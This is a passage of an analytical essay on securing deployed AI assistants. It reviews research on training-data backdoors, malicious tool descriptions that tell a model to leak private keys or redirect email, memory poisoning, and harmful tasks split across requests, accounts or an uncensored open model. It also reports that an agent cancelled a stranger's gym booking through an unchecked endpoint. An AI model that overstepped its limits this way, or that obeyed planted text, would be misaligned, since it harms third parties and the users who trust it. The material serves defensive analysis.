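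They also planted a more harmful backdoor during fine-tuning, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with dangerous requests followed by a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, was enough to make models answer over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger.

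Outsiders can't easily reach fine-tuning data because developers usually collect it privately, but they might infiltrate a contractor that supplies it. If the company fine-tunes the assistant on its own correspondence, it takes on the developer's job of vetting the data for that stage. It can record who supplied each example and leave out mail from strangers.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

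Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the web text used to train three small models. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's website, which the attacker could change at any time.

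One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at the targeted company. The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Model size | Ordinary folder name | Rare string |
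|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived clean training, and it was stronger in larger models. The models in the table learned it from ordinary-looking prose, such as a technical note stating that a certain path calls for a certain command. Poisoned documents that imitated conversations worked much worse, reaching only 3.2% on the largest model with the folder-name trigger. This makes filtering harder, because a developer can search web text for suspicious conversations more easily than for one false sentence in a technical note.

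These results do not show that 250 documents can plant a dangerous command. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run that used the weaker, rare-string trigger. Nobody has reported results for the folder-name trigger with so few documents. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, so Hu and colleagues are extrapolating when they predict that large models are at least as vulnerable.

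Developers can reduce the risk by preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. For datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, they can also store a hash of each page to detect later changes. The hash can't detect poison that was already on the page when the publisher made the list.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

A company can't find a backdoor by checking that its model performs well. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, while the clean model scored 58.3%. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that leaks credentials only when its system prompt gives a date in 2026. A company that tested the agent in December 2025 would have seen no leak.

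Detectors that examine the model itself have a better chance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of them on average would still raise no alarms about one time in twenty. The scanner did less well on backdoors that made models write insecure code, which varies each time.

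A detector may not need to find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model with a deployment-related trigger. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, which could give an investigator a clue, although none of the phrases set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models, however, rarely responded to similar triggers, so how exact the match must be seems to depend on how the attacker planted the trigger.

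Backdoors can sometimes be removed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that made them easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger.

All this requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that runs an open-weight model can try a scanner, but one that rents a closed model has to rely on the model's developer. Both companies can limit what their models can do. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, least privilege and checks on commands before they run, because a backdoored agent must eventually issue the harmful command, whatever triggers it. The default-deny check that stops a hijacked assistant from mailing the bank details to a stranger also stops a backdoored one.

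### Tools whose descriptions give orders

A model decides how to use a tool by reading a description that the tool's developer wrote. The security company Invariant Labs showed in *MCP Security Notification* (2025) that an attacker can put instructions in this description. Its researchers connected Cursor, a programming agent, to a tool advertised as adding two numbers. The full description, which users normally don't see, contained instructions for the model to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool in an extra field. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the keys.

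In another test, the researchers connected a trustworthy email tool alongside the malicious adding tool, whose description now claimed that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent sent its mail to that address even when the user named a different recipient. An attacker can therefore redirect a trusted tool even if the agent never calls the malicious one.

Reading the full description before connecting a tool would expose both tricks, but a tool's developer can rewrite the description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which means accepting only the approved version. In simplified form:

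```
current = hash(tool.description + tool.parameters)
if current != approved[tool.name]: disable(tool)
```

With this check, the model reads only descriptions that someone at the company has approved. The check doesn't help if that person overlooked a hostile instruction. It also doesn't cover code that runs on the tool developer's own server, which only the developer can inspect. That code could begin copying data or returning hostile text while the description stays the same. A pinned tool that the company runs itself also gets no security fixes until someone approves the new version.

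The six agencies recommend a registry of approved tools, which prevents employees from connecting whatever they find online. A public registry offers less protection if anyone can publish in it. Invariant Labs points to the Python Package Index, a public library of software, where attackers have been able to upload packages and later add harmful code.

Invariant Labs also released a scanner, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), that looks for malicious tool descriptions and later changes to them. Software can detect a change with certainty by comparing hashes, but recognising a malicious description is as difficult as recognising any other injection. Invariant Labs, which sells such protection, gave demonstrations but no success rates. For the office assistant, a rule that outgoing mail may go only to the recipient the employee chose would have stopped the redirected email even if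 nobody had noticed the malicious description.

### Notes that outlast the attack

A hostile email normally affects only the session in which the assistant reads it. But if the assistant saves part of the email as a note, or someone files the email in a shared folder that the assistant searches, the text can reappear in later sessions whenever the subject comes up. Permission checks at retrieval don't prevent this, because the employee using the assistant is usually allowed to read the planted text.

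Let $w$ be the probability that the attacker's text gets into memory, and $r$ the probability that the assistant retrieves it and acts on it in any later session. If the sessions are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one harmful action in $n$ sessions as

$$w\,\bigl(1 - (1 - r)^n\bigr).$$

With $w$ at 50% and $r$ at 5%, the attacker has a 2.5% chance of success in one session and a 46% chance over 50 sessions.

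Attacks on agent memory can succeed at high rates in tests. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an attack that needs only ordinary queries to the agent. The attack's developers claimed that more than 95% of injections reached memory and that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but the later paper describes their test conditions as largely idealised. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and poisoned memory corrupted their behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. Text that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than text from users, which is a concern for assistants that read mail from outside.

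*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) compared five memory systems on 155 long tasks, each spanning several sessions. All five were vulnerable to poisoning, though the effects varied widely, and poison tailored to the memory system worked better. A deployer therefore can't assume that a result for one memory system applies to another.

The tested defences help only partly. In *MemPoison*, sanitising the memory reduced the corruption rate to 27% overall, but it ranged from 8% on the first of three difficulty levels to 37% on the third. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack had to store the same text hundreds of times, so deleting duplicates would defeat it. A single well-worded note would get past that defence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning.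 It also finds that saving and retrieving notes more freely makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison. In the formula, this raises both $w$ and $r$.

The assistant writes its own memory notes, so the origin of the information in them is easily lost. A note based on a stranger's email will look like the assistant's own work unless the software records the email as its source. If a note combines the email with a colleague's file, the software should record both sources, much as FIDES carries labels from one piece of data to the next.

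A company that runs its own memory store can track the source of every entry, which it could never do for the model's training data. It can require approval before a stranger's text is saved as a lasting note, make notes expire, and delete everything derived from an email that turns out to be malicious. A company that rents a ready-made assistant can do this only if the vendor keeps records of each entry's source and shares them.

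A note can be false even when the records about it are accurate, because a thief may be writing from the supplier's account. Before paying into a new bank account, the employee should call the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

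## Where the guidance gives no workable rule

The company with the office assistant could follow all eight principles and still have to settle some questions without their help.

### Misuse split across harmless requests

Suppose an employee plans to defraud the company's customers. On Monday he asks the assistant which customers have overdue invoices. On Wednesday he asks for a polite payment reminder, and on Friday for help changing the account number on a letter template. An honest colleague in accounts might make any of these requests, so a classifier that judges one exchange at a time has no basis for flagging them.

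The closest advice comes from ASD's ACSC and its partners, who recommend monitoring agents to "identify unusual patterns". None of these requests is unusual by itself, and the agencies don't specify whether to look for patterns in one conversation, one employee's requests or everyone's.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with invoices or audit records, and had a model divide each into about six steps. Three safety classifiers given one step at a time labeled about 97% of the steps harmless. Leading closed agents usually refused the tasks when given them whole but rarely refused the individual steps.

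Monitors do better when the whole scheme takes place in one conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. When tasks were split up, monitors that judged the agent's actions rated a harmful task as more suspicious than a harmless one about 95% of the time. But they were poor at timing the alarm. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm would disrupt honest work if raised at message 1 and be too late by message 71.

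An attacker can also spread the pieces of an attack over several accounts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) described defences that remember earlier requests as promising. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares similar requests across accounts. They hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

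| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor compares | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing outside the conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Requests across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Nothing outside the conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Requests across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The gain is modest, and attacks probably make up far fewer than 1 in 100 conversations in ordinary traffic. Brown and colleagues write that the monitor does not solve the problem.

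Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove a limit on any such monitor. They assume that the service can't tell which accounts belong together, and that honest users ask for the same pieces in a way that looks the same. If the attacker gets one try at each piece, the lowest attack success rate that even an ideal defender can achieve is

$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\},$$

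where $B$ is the expected number of harmless requests the defender blocks, and $D$ is the number he would have to block to stop every task. In their data, $D$ was 1,998 out of 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. A defender willing to block only 1% of them would therefore still let about 94% of attacks succeed.

The limit is less severe when honest users return through recognisable accounts and the attacker uses new ones. A defender can then stop a single attempt with almost no downside by blocking newcomers. But if the attacker can retry, the attacker's success rate rises to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

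Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs something besides the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, a real cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. An employer has more of these than a public service does. It issues its employees' accounts, so it can examine all the requests from an employee's work account together, though he could make others from a private account elsewhere. It can also require a second person to approve any change to the account number on its invoices, which would stop this fraud however he obtained the letter.

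### Deception without an instruction

Suppose the company also has an agent that chooses and orders office equipment. A seller posts dozens of false reviews praising a poor printer, and the agent buys it. The reviews contain no instructions, so a prompt injection detector has nothing to find. A design such as CaMeL would keep the reviews from changing the agent's plan, but not from supplying a false rating.

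ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that agents should "consider the trust level of data sources". This helps an agent rank a colleague's file above a stranger's email. But nearly all product reviews come from strangers, so an agent that ignored strangers would lose the honest reviews too.

The agencies also recommend checking critical facts against several sources, which works only if the sources are independent. Suppose a favourable review is three times as likely for a good printer as for a bad one. By Bayes' rule, five independent favourable reviews multiply the odds that the printer is good by $3^5 = 243$. But the agent usually can't tell who wrote the reviews, and if the seller wrote all five, they should leave the odds unchanged, because he would have praised the printer either way.

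The agencies do address persuasion in one setting, the choice of tools. They warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format that avoids such language. The company could similarly use software to reduce each seller's offer to a price, a delivery date and a warranty before the agent sees it. This would remove the sales talk but not a false warranty. It also wouldn't settle how to distinguish advertising from an attack, since honest sellers try to persuade buyers too.

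The company has more control over what the agent relies on and how much it can spend. The company can give more weight to records that sellers can't write, such as its own history of deliveries and repairs, and it can cap orders from new suppliers. Human approval helps only if the employee checks something other than the same reviews.

### Harm without an attacker

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the user, named only as Andrew, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude. He asked the agent to book a morning class, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. He was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

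The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. According to the message quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent cancelled the first person's place as a test, which moved Andrew up to third. Andrew asked it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

The story depends largely on Andrew's own account. Some of Schneier's readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products. The booking company told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Missing permission checks are common enough to make the account plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice about the reported incident the next day, but it cited the ABC report rather than an investigation of its own. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had also drawn attention to an incident in which OpenAI's agents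 broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

Rules written for hostile input only partly apply to the gym case. Andrew's request was the trusted instruction, and nobody had planted text for the software to separate or screen. Least privilege is more relevant, but Andrew had no right to cancel other people's bookings. The agent could do it because the gym's server didn't enforce that limit. A default-deny check on the agent's side could have allowed bookings in Andrew's name and blocked all cancellations. But whoever writes such a check has to know which requests the booking system accepts, and people use agents on unfamiliar websites partly to avoid learning that.

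ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend clear objectives with "explicit 'do-not-do' rules". In *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Engadget asks whether Andrew should have requested a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". Few users would think to add that, and nobody can list every shortcut in advance. The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain, but this agent evidently didn't treat its test as something to ask about. Their advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks doesn't help either, because booking a gym class looks like such a task.

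The directorate's August statement is a better starting point. In it, the directorate recommends that a person review an agent's actions, "particularly where interactions with third-party services or other users may occur". Reviewing every such interaction would interrupt nearly everything the office assistant does, since even a reply to a supplier affects someone else. A narrower rule would let the agent create or change its user's own records, but require approval before it changes or deletes anyone else's. The software would need a reliable way to tell who owns each record, which a badly built website may not provide.

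It is also unclear who is legally responsible for the harm. The six agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability in their policies, but a company's policy can't determine its liability to people outside the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that three Australian computer offences might cover such conduct, and that each requires proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had only asked for a place in a class, and no charges have been reported.

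### Open-weight models without their safeguards

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals and run it without classifiers. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend "guardrails that agents cannot override" and want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. These measures help the person running an agent control it, but that person can remove the guardrails and doesn't have to prove to anyone that the code is unmodified.

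Security principles can still help a company that runs an open-weight model for its own staff and wants to keep the safeguards. The company can store the model where employees can't alter it, check the files' hashes, and send every request through a classifier. But it then has to do work that the developer of a closed model would normally do, such as updating the classifier when someone finds a new jailbreak.

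The company can't control a model on an outsider's computer. Two experiments suggest that this matters even when the strongest models remain closed and well guarded. Sun and colleagues took an open model whose refusals had been removed and gave it 491 programming tasks with unauthorised aims, all of which commercial models had refused. It divided the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and sent them to a guarded service. The combined answers worked in a sandbox for 262 tasks that the open model couldn't complete alone. Brown and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it directed agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2, which received only parts of each exercise.

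A weak model without safeguards can gain some of a guarded model's ability. This makes it harder for developers to decide whether to release open weights, since they can patch a closed service but can't recall downloaded copies. But open weights also let a company keep confidential mail on its own computers and scan the model for backdoors.

A deployer doesn't make that decision but has to plan for its consequences. It should assume that the people writing to its staff have a model that never refuses a request, so a fluent, well-researched email isn't evidence that the sender is honest.

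### How much risk is acceptable

David C questions the use of language models in systems that "cannot tolerate the remaining risk", but he gives no figure for how much risk is too much. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to expand or reduce its autonomy based on evaluations. They don't say what evaluation result should lead to either change.

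Researchers set numerical limits on false alarms rather than successful attacks, and these limits vary widely. Pramod and colleagues let a monitor flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, while Sun and colleagues allow false alarms on 1% of harmless requests that resemble part of an attack and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

A common threshold for attack success would be useful because a buyer could write it into a contract, and an insurer or regulator could check whether an assistant met it. A company that had to commit to a number before testing would also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever its assistant scored was good enough.

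The main objection is that the rate depends on the attacker as well as the system, so vendors could meet a threshold by choosing an easy test. A single threshold also can't suit every action.

A deployer can set a separate threshold for each action by starting from the loss it can bear. Suppose it receives $n$ hostile emails a year, each successful one costs $L$, and it will accept an expected loss of $B$ a year. The highest success rate $q$ it can tolerate is

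$$q = \frac{B}{nL}.$$

With 1,000 hostile emails and a budget of £1,000 for losses, an assistant that could leak bank details at a cost of £500,000 would need an attack success rate below 1 in 500,000. A read-only assistant that could only spoil a £50 summary would need a rate below 2%. Claude Opus 5's rate of 0.2% on single attempts would be low enough for the second assistant but 1,000 times too high for the first.

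Testing could confirm only the more lenient limit. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below $q$, a tester needs about $3/q$ independent attempts with no successes. That is about 150 attempts for the read-only assistant and 1.5 million for the one that can send mail. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

For severe losses, it is therefore more practical to limit the damage than the success rate. The company can decide that no single email may cost it more than £5,000, and remove permissions until the worst outcome would cost less than that. It still has to estimate what a leak would cost, but it doesn't have to predict how good attackers will become.

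A company that sets its own limit may count only its own losses. Andrew lost nothing when his agent removed the stranger from the waiting list, so a limit on his losses would have allowed it. A regulator could require deployers to count harm to outsiders as well.
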